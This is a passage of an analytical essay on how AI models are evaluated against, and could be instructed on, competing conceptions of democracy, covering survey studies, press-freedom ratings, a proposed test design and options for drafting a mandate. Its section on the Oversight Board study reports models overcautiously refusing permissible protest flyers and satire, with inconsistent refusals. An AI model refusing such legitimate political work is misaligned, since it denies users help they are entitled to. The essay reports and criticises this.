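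Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the leaders by V-Dem's four types of regime: closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. They then merged the last two into one democratic group. This is standard practice in political science, but it discards the distinction between the minimalist and liberal-constitutional conceptions. A model whose answers favored all fairly elected leaders equally could get the same score as one whose answers strongly favored those whose power courts limit. Researchers could recover some of this information by reanalyzing the existing answers with the two groups kept separate.

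Even then, approval of a leader is an indirect measure, because committed democrats could disagree about the same leader. One question is whether the model approves of Claudia Sheinbaum's leadership of Mexico. A liberal constitutionalist might say no because of the judicial elections, while a majoritarian might say yes because she won on a platform that included them. Others might answer based on crime or the economy.

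In a third experiment, the models named role models for 222 nationalities. About 38 percent of the names in English were political figures. Another AI model classified 36 percent of those figures as authoritarian, compared with 42 percent of the political figures named in Mandarin. The names included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. The models may have treated "role model" as meaning someone historically important. When the researchers defined the term as someone worth imitating, the models named fewer authoritarian figures but still named some. Such answers are a good reason to correct a model that gives them to schoolchildren, but they aren't evidence of how the model defines democracy.

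Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, combined four questionnaires. Two measured right-wing authoritarianism and preference for social hierarchy. Five questions from the World Values Survey asked how good it would be to have a democracy, a strong leader unchecked by parliament, army rule, rule by experts or religious law. Nine from the Pew Research Center asked about the importance of particular democratic principles. Six models from six countries answered in the main language of the country where their developers work. The table leaves out social hierarchy, and higher scores are supposed to be more democratic throughout:

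| Model | Country | Authoritarianism scale | World Values Survey | Pew (maximum 90) | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM | Poland | 80 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Le Chat | France | 78 | 12 | 90 | 95.7 |
| ChatGPT | United States | 74 | 14 | 90 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek | China | 64 | 12 | 89 | 33.0 |
| GigaChat | Russia | 64 | 9.5 | 90 | 19.8 |
| JAIS | United Arab Emirates | 52 | 14 | 89 | 0 |

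The combined index's dramatic scores don't mean much. It ranks the six models against each other, so a score of 0 means that a model came last, not that it opposes democracy. JAIS, which ranked lowest, came within a point of the maximum on the Pew questions. It also tied for the best score on the World Values Survey questions, where the top-ranked PLLuM came fifth. Those are the only questions about whole systems of government. The index weights the questionnaires by how scores vary across the six models, which may have nothing to do with each questionnaire's importance to democracy.

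Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik conclude that models reflect the political culture of the countries that produce them. That may be true, but each model answered in a different language, and the Mandarin results show that language alone can change a model's answers. In Hall's test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 resisted nearly as often as Claude Fable 5, which is another reason for doubt.

The Pew questions show most clearly how these questionnaires define democracy. They cover honest elections, freedom for opposition parties, impartial courts, gender equality, free speech, religious freedom, an uncensored press, an uncensored internet and freedom for human rights groups. The first two would satisfy a minimalist. The rest are mainly liberal rights, although other conceptions need some of them too. None covers whether parliament or a court should have the last word, whether citizens should vote directly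 on laws, or whether leaders should have to justify their decisions. Six models scoring 89 or 90 might answer differently on all of these.

The authoritarianism scale goes further by scoring respondents as more democratic if they agree that gays and lesbians are as healthy and moral as anyone else. Dworkin could defend linking this view to democracy, since he thought citizens must show equal concern for one another. On the minimalist conception, a voter who disagrees is wrong about gay people but may still be a good democrat. A developer who used this scale to check compliance with a democratic-values mandate would also be testing for liberal social attitudes.

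### Models as judges of countries

Some studies come closer to the test request "Is this country a democracy?" by having models do the work of V-Dem's experts. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 the experts' questions for 171 countries in 2023. Each country had 53 questions, such as whether the media are biased against opposition parties, and most had four or five possible answers. The exercise cost less than €150, while hiring people would probably have cost tens of thousands.

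Both models agreed fairly well with the experts about a country's relative strengths and weaknesses, with an average correlation of 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. But GPT-4o scored countries 0.28 points lower than the experts on average, and Llama scored them 0.5 points higher. Llama's scores were higher than the experts' in 97 percent of countries. The models nearly matched the experts where the experts agreed with one another and differed most where they didn't. Averaging the two models' scores reduced the gap to about 0.1, but only because one model happened to score countries too low and the other too high.

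The 53 questions come from all five of V-Dem's indices, the widest range of any of these tests, but Weidmann and colleagues average the answers for each country. A model that rated only courts harshly could therefore get the same average as one that rated only public consultation harshly. The data are public, so someone could calculate the gap for each index.

Separate gaps would still mostly show how a model judges facts. Whether the media are biased against the opposition is the same question for a minimalist and a liberal constitutionalist, but they disagree about how much the answer matters. To learn which conception a model follows, researchers would have to ask it to weigh a biased press against a fair vote, and none of V-Dem's questions involve that comparison.

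A model's factual errors can also look like a strict conception of democracy. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom in 180 countries with the World Press Freedom Index, which Reporters Without Borders compiles. All six models underrated press freedom on average, by between 6 points (DeepSeek) and 17 points (ChatGPT) out of 100. ChatGPT underrated 97 percent of the countries.

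The models' ratings fell furthest below the index for countries with a free press, by about 2.5 more points for each additional 10 points of press freedom. Loaiza and colleagues suggest that journalists in free countries report threats to the press while censors elsewhere suppress such reports, so models train on more bad news about freer countries. This explanation is plausible but untested. Part of the pattern may simply come from the models avoiding extreme scores, which would make them underrate the highest-scoring countries most. Five of the six models also rated their developer's home country more favorably than their other ratings would predict. DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above the index.

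Suppose a model tells someone in Norway that their country is less democratic than they think because its press isn't free enough. The model might be applying a demanding liberal standard, or it might have the facts about the Norwegian press wrong. The answer would look the same either way, so a test of which conception of democracy a model applies has to give the model the facts.

### Criticizing governments that punish criticism

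In most of these tests a model does well by refusing or disapproving, but the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) measured whether models would help people criticize those in power. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

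The models refused 34 percent of requests about the first group and 14 percent about the second. The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer about Thailand's king, saying it couldn't violate the country's laws against insulting the monarchy. Claude Sonnet 4 said it didn't make protest flyers about any political leader, but it made all five requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

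The pattern doesn't match the speech laws exactly. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, where criticism is legal, compared with 47.5 percent for the other four permissive places. Grok 4 Fast didn't refuse any requests about any place. The Oversight Board can't tell whether the overall difference comes from training data, deliberate restrictions or something else, and it warns that the reasons models give for refusing are unreliable.

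The models also answered questions about whether to support these governments or protest against them. When they gave a clear answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. But they were less likely to answer that there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones, often because protesting there is dangerous. A questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes can therefore show that a model disapproves of a government but miss that it also discourages people from opposing it.

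The Board judges models by international human rights law, especially the right to free expression, and it chose its two groups of countries by their speech laws. This is again a liberal standard. A minimalist might have put Turkey, where the opposition contests national elections, in a different group from China. But the standard hardly affects the verdict here, because no conception of democracy gives an AI model a reason to refuse to write a limerick mocking a king. The result does show why a test shouldn't reward refusal alone, since a model that declined every political request would get a perfect score on Hall's test and fail the Board's completely.

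### A test that would tell the conceptions apart

Researchers have a good reason to avoid disputed cases, because they need right answers that most people accept in order to score models. A test that distinguishes between the five conceptions would have no such answers. It would describe what a model does, and the developer would decide whether that was the behavior it wanted.

Such a test could use the four test requests on which the conceptions differ, set in an imaginary country, much as Chu and colleagues did in their survey. The prompt would state that elections are free, the opposition is active and the press is critical, so that every model would work from the same facts. Each request would come in two versions that differ in one respect, because a change in a model's response between versions is much easier to interpret than a single refusal. A model might refuse to plan a sit-in,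 for example, either because the sit-in defies the council's authority or because it is illegal.

| Request | First version | Second version | Telling result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court bill | Judges can still strike down election laws | Judges can't strike down any laws | Minimalist: objects only to the second |
| Court bill | A simple majority can later restore the court's power | Only a two-thirds majority can restore it | Majoritarian: objects only to the second |
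| Campaign messages | Each voter sees only the facts chosen for them | All voters get the same facts, and every message is on a public page | Deliberative: declines only the first |
| Library protest | A lawful rally for an evening hearing | An unlawful, peaceful sit-in for the same hearing | Participatory: helps fully with both |
| "Is this country a democracy?" | The constitutional court can strike down laws | Parliament has ended that power after a long public debate | Liberal-constitutional: gives the second country a lower rating |

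A liberal-constitutional model would also stand out on the court bills by refusing all four versions. On the last request, the prompt should add that an independent tribunal still decides election disputes in both countries, because otherwise a minimalist model would have a reason to lower its rating too. A majoritarian model might even raise its rating, since elected representatives now make the final decision.

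Some of these results would be ambiguous. Gutmann and Thompson want citizens to keep decisions open to revision, so a deliberative model might also object to the two-thirds rule. Testers would have to check its answer about the campaign messages before calling the model majoritarian. A model that helps with the sit-in may be applying a participatory conception of democracy, or it may help with almost anything, as Grok 4 tended to in *Blind Refusal*. Testers could distinguish these with a third version in which the protesters plan to block a hearing where their opponents are due to speak. Of the two, only the participatory model would refuse to help.

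The other four test requests would serve as controls. A model that sends voters a false polling date, or writes a law letting a minister close critical newspapers, isn't following any of the five conceptions. If a model won't give voters the correct date, it is so cautious that its other refusals are weak evidence of which conception it follows.

Testers would need to word each request in many ways, because small changes in phrasing can alter an answer, and to use several languages, because of the differences between English and Mandarin. People who don't know which model wrote an answer could record whether it helped, helped with objections, or refused. With 100 answers to each version, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance. If a model declined 80 of the private campaign messages and 15 of the public ones, that would be strong evidence of a deliberative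 standard. If it declined 80 of each, it would probably just be avoiding political campaigns.

Most models would probably mix conceptions of democracy. OpenAI's rule against targeted persuasion should make its models look deliberative on the campaign messages, but they would probably still draft the court bill. Anthropic's training against "undermining liberal democracy" might push Claude toward refusing the bill. A model could also draft the bill without objection and then, in a separate conversation, rate the country as less democratic because the bill had passed. Its developer would have to decide whether it wants a model that helps elected governments do things the model describes as undemocratic. Waldron would see nothing wrong with the help but would dispute the rating, and Dworkin would say the reverse.

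## Ways to write the mandate when people disagree about democracy

A test can show a developer that its model drafts the court bill, but whether the mandate allows this depends on the mandate's wording. A drafter has at least five options. The table gives a sample clause for each and describes how a model trained on that clause would probably handle the court bill and the 40,000 true campaign messages, each chosen for its reader.

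| Option | Sample clause | Court bill | Tailored messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one conception | "An AI system must not help anyone remove the limits that rights, courts and the separation of powers place on elected governments." | Refuse | Write them |
| Protect only the shared core | "An AI system must not help anyone rig a competitive election, cancel one to stay in power, or punish peaceful opposition." | Draft it | Write them |
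| List components | "An AI system must respect participation, freedom, equality, the rule of law, knowledge and transparency." | Unclear | Unclear |
| Defer to each country | "An AI system must respect democracy as the constitution of the country concerned defines it." | Draft it if the constitution allows the change | Write them in most countries |
| Name harms | "An AI system must not help anyone mislead voters about how to vote, forge election records, or invent citizens who seem to support a cause." | Draft it | Write them |

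### Naming one conception

The sample clause is liberal-constitutional, but a drafter could name any of the five conceptions. A majoritarian clause would have the model draft the bill, and a deliberative one would have it decline the messages. A clause that names one conception would be fairly easy for graders to apply, and users could predict what the model will refuse.

Naming one conception of democracy in the mandate also writes one side of a live political dispute into software. A Mexican official who thinks voters should choose judges would get a refusal because a company, or a foreign legislature, holds the opposite view. The drafter can reply that every model ends up with some mixture of conceptions, and that people can criticize a conception more easily when the rule names it. This reply is stronger for a company than for a legislature, because if one developer adopts the liberal-constitutional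 conception and another the majoritarian one, the official can switch products. A law that binds every developer removes that choice.

### Is a shared core neutral?

A clause protecting competitive elections and basic liberties would match what people in most surveyed countries call democratic. All five conceptions include these protections, which can make the clause seem neutral, but only the minimalist conception stops there. The liberal constitutionalist would not call the sample clause neutral because it does not protect the court, and neither would the deliberative theorist, because it does not protect the shared debate.

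The process of finding a core can also favor some people over others. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers asked about 1,000 people what a good answer to particular prompts should do or avoid. They then reduced each prompt's criteria, about 15 on average, to at most four that were popular and compatible. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for relevant Islamic context, and another ruled out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The final four include neither, though they call for a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that such cores often reflect the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

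Even when people share a value, they may disagree about what it means. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that nearly everyone wants truthfulness but that people have different ideas of what makes a claim true, and called such values "empty signifiers". The term "fair election" could easily be an empty signifier too.

The best defense of the core is that it is modest. A refusal stops one side, whereas a model that follows the sample clause will write the court bill for the government and a leaflet against it for the judges' supporters. The two kinds of help aren't equal, because the government has the votes to pass its bill and its opponents can only argue against it. But if the bill passes, voters can still replace the parliament that passed it.

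### Listing components without ranking them

A drafter who wants more than the core could list everything that matters about democracy. The six "pillars" in the sample clause come from *Framework for Democratic AI Governance* (Ojanen, Björk and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki and its partners. The framework is meant to help European policymakers analyze AI's effects, not to instruct a model, and it doesn't rank the pillars. Elections and the separation of powers both fall under the rule-of-law pillar.

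The rule-of-law pillar includes checks and balances, which is a reason to refuse to draft the court bill, but the participation pillar requires government to respond to the will of the citizens, which is a reason to draft it. The pillars also conflict over the messages. Ojanen and colleagues list tailored information as one way AI can help people participate, but the knowledge pillar calls for a well-informed electorate, and the tenants in the example never learn that the court also upheld a rent cap.

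Ojanen and colleagues describe a similar conflict in AI policy. When a company releases a model openly, outsiders can inspect it, which serves transparency, but propagandists can use it too, which damages public knowledge. A government that restricts access to prevent misuse may concentrate power in a few AI companies. Someone who consults the six pillars will notice all these effects and still not know whether to restrict access.

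Developers have also put such lists into training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) aimed to teach a model values from the start of training instead of at the end. They had another model add short first-person reflections to about 10 percent of the training documents, citing relevant entries from a list of values. Entry 6.2, "Democratic Norms and Oversight", requires respect for "democratic processes, free elections, and checks and balances". It prohibits election disinformation, undermining democratic institutions and glorifying an authoritarian seizure of power.

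That entry alone gives a model a reason to resist the court bill, and a separate entry on concentrated power, which endorses the separation of powers, gives it another. On the other side, an entry on autonomy gives communities the right to decide how they are governed. Minder and colleagues don't rank these entries, but a list with more entries on limiting power than on collective self-government will tend to favor limits.

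Under their guidelines, the model writing the reflections should "map the disagreement rather than take a side" on politically contested issues. Mapping the disagreement is easier in a comment on a news article than in reply to a minister who wants a bill. It is also hard to test, because each question in their main test of the values has four answers, only one of which complies with the list. Anyone who added a question about the court bill would have to decide which answer was right, even if that answer was to set out both positions.

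The trained models did end up with priorities. In a separate set of moral dilemmas, the models that saw the reflections from the start put truthfulness and justice first, while the others put learning and creativity first. The models were small and the dilemmas weren't about democracy, so the result doesn't show how a larger model would treat the court bill, but it suggests that a model will form priorities even if the list it is given is unranked.

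A defender of the list could point out that judges routinely apply unranked bills of rights, and that a list keeps a model from overlooking something important. But judges publish their reasons and can follow or overrule earlier decisions, whereas a model may resolve the same conflict differently in its next conversation. A drafter who uses a list should at least require the model to tell the user which components conflict and which one it put first.

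### Deferring to each country's constitution

Under the fourth clause, a model would treat the same bill differently in different countries. Where parliament can amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote, the model would draft the bill as an amendment but not as an ordinary law. Germany's constitution forbids amending some principles, so the model might refuse there. In Israel in 2023, it would have been unclear what the clause required, because the dispute was partly about whether the court could review a Basic Law. Constitutions rarely mention tailored messages, and many protect political speech, so the model would usually write such messages.

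Deferring to each country's constitution respects real differences between democracies, but it also has the model defer to governments that aren't democratic. In China, the model would defend one-party rule as democracy. The drafter could limit the clause to countries where voters can remove the government in competitive elections, but that brings back the shared core as the test for which constitutions deserve deference. The clause would still help explain why Britain's courts may have less power than Mexico's. It would also need to specify which country's constitution applies when a request involves more than one. Otherwise, the model might apply Thailand's and refuse to write a flyer criticizing the Thai king for a user in Australia.

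*Living constitutions* (2026) suggests another kind of national document, for "sovereign" models that serve a particular country. The public would help draft, test, criticize and revise a set of principles for the AI itself. Such a document could cover tailored messages, which few national constitutions do, and would reflect what people want now. But its organizers would first need a conception of democracy to decide who takes part and how to settle disagreements.

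### Naming harms and leaving out "democracy"

The last clause avoids the disputed word. Like a ban on false polling dates, a ban on forged election records is something people who disagree about democracy can all support, and developers can test whether a model follows it.

The drafter still needs a view of democracy to decide what goes on the list. A deliberative democrat would want to include "messages that hide relevant facts from some voters", while a minimalist would prefer to leave it out. Sometimes an entry under another value can cover the same conduct. The list used by Minder and colleagues has an entry under honesty against creating false impressions "even through technically true statements", which would cover the message to tenants.

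A list of harms will also miss harms its author didn't foresee. Orbán's allies gained control of Origo through contracts and a sale, neither of which would appear on a sensible list of prohibited acts. Defenders of a list can reply that a legislature can add new harms as it recognizes them, and that a vague clause about "democracy" wouldn't reliably have stopped the sale either. Even a specific prohibition doesn't guarantee compliance, as *SpecEval* found with OpenAI's rule on political manipulation, but a tester can at least measure the failure to comply.

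### Refusing where all agree and presenting the rest as contested

A drafter could combine a core with a duty to explain:

> An AI system must refuse to help with acts that are undemocratic under all five conceptions in the annex. It must help with other political requests and briefly tell the user why some people would consider them undemocratic.

Under this layered rule, the model would draft the court bill and mention that the court may be the only check on a governing majority. It would write the 40,000 messages and warn the campaign that voters won't see the facts sent to other voters.

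The choice of conceptions in the annex affects what the model will help with. If the annex's author added the Chinese government's "whole-process people's democracy", which doesn't require competitive elections, canceling an election would no longer be undemocratic under every conception listed, and the model would have to help cancel one. The author has to leave that conception out and take responsibility for doing so.

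When the conceptions disagree about whether the AI should refuse, the rule also has it help. Even if a liberal constitutionalist wants the bill stopped, the AI helps the government with it and adds only a paragraph of objections. Lowering the threshold to three of the five conceptions would only replace unanimity with majority rule among theories. The reason to accept this bias toward helping is that a company with no electoral mandate should need a very strong case before it stops anyone's political activity. That reason is close to the majoritarian argument against judges, so it won't persuade everyone. The rule still seems better than the alternatives because it prevents the clearest abuses and doesn't hide the disputes it leaves open.

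### Is "contested" a deliberative ideal?

A minister who asks for a bill and receives objections with it has to consider reasons, even unwanted ones. That sounds like the deliberative conception of democracy. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that aligning models for deliberation requires a commitment to equal voice, mutual respect and reasoned justification, and that this commitment may conflict with users' preference for agreement and comfort.

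*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three ways to handle disagreement. Under "Overton pluralism", a model presents a range of reasonable answers, as the layered rule requires. Under "distributional pluralism", its answers match the distribution of opinion in a population. If 70 percent of citizens supported the court bill, a model asked many times for its opinion would support it about 70 percent of the time. Under "steerable pluralism", people can have the model adopt a particular perspective. A majoritarian might prefer distributional pluralism, which gives every citizen's opinion equal weight regardless of how good the reasons for it are.

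Presenting a matter as contested favors the deliberative conception, but how much depends on what the model does. A short note telling the minister that the matter is contested has wider support. Waldron respects New Zealand's similar warnings to legislators, and a minimalist could welcome a note that helps voters judge the government. Requiring balance in the minister's speech itself, or in a leaflet by a nurse on strike, is more specific to the deliberative conception. A drafter who wants broad agreement should require the note without requiring balance in the speech.

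### Who should choose

OpenAI has tried asking the public, in a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States (*Collective alignment*, 2025). The same participants supplied the criteria for *CoVal*. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

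One of the gaps concerned almost the same kind of tailored message. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, reports that many participants wanted models to produce more tailored political content. OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individualized political targeting, but clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician or party.

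OpenAI had a reasonable argument for declining. Participants ranked answers to particular prompts and may not have considered what would happen if campaigns sent millions of such messages. A deliberative theorist would want them to consider that and rank the answers again. A majoritarian would say the company asked people for their views and then overruled them, though 1,000 people who read English aren't an electorate. OpenAI also said it was less likely to change its higher-ranking rules in response to public input, much as a constitution protects some provisions from ordinary majorities.

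*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control depends on who takes part at which stage and how their input affects the outcome. In OpenAI's study, the public took part only in the middle of the process. The company selected the prompts, decided which proposed changes to adopt, and didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for such transfers of power, called the Democracy Levels. They illustrate it with rules on AI persuasion, so it adapts easily to tailored messages:

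| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A citizens' panel makes recommendations, which the company interprets |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The panel writes the rules, which apply unless the company vetoes or amends them in a way fixed in advance |
| L3 | Binds the company | The company must adopt the panel's rules if they are feasible |
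| L4 | Begins automatically | A set event, such as a planned model release, triggers a new binding process |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies, with checks on one another, also decide when and how to hold such processes |

By these definitions, OpenAI's study was at L1. Ovadya and colleagues tentatively also place Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI at L1. In that project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for a model. They put the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts at L4, although the Board was not designed to represent the public. The level measures only how much power has moved. Ovadya and colleagues separately assess whether participants are representative, informed and able to deliberate, and they warn that moving up the scale with a poor process could bind a company to a bad decision.

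Ovadya and colleagues mostly have in mind deliberative processes whose participants are usually chosen by lot. A majoritarian could ask why 200 randomly chosen people should bind a company when millions of voters have elected a parliament. Pateman could object that people outside the panel get no practice in governing. A liberal constitutionalist would ask who protects people the panel outvotes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises this concern about Collective Constitutional AI, where the principles most participants chose would govern the model even for users who rejected them. *Position* (2026) adds that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, so a legitimate process can still produce bad norms.

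Better sampling only partly answers these objections. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes training models on ratings from panels drawn by lot to match the population, but acknowledges that demographic balance doesn't fully account for democratic legitimacy. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) reports a harsher criticism from Schuster and Kilov, who argue that all current proposals for democratic alignment rely on undemocratic procedures. Leaving the choice to experts or a company's staff would avoid that criticism, but only because this approach doesn't claim to be democratic.

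Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision substantially affects outsiders who can't easily opt out. A rule about court bills is a good example, since citizens have to live under the resulting constitution whether or not they use the model. An elected legislature is probably the most widely acceptable author of a legal mandate, because all five conceptions give elections some role and voters can replace the legislators.

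A governing majority that plans to weaken its constitutional court has an interest in a clause that lets models draft the bill to do it. A citizens' panel could publicly recommend wording for the clause, so that legislators would have to explain any departure from it. The legislature could also delay the clause from taking effect until after the next election, when the majority that wrote it might be in opposition.
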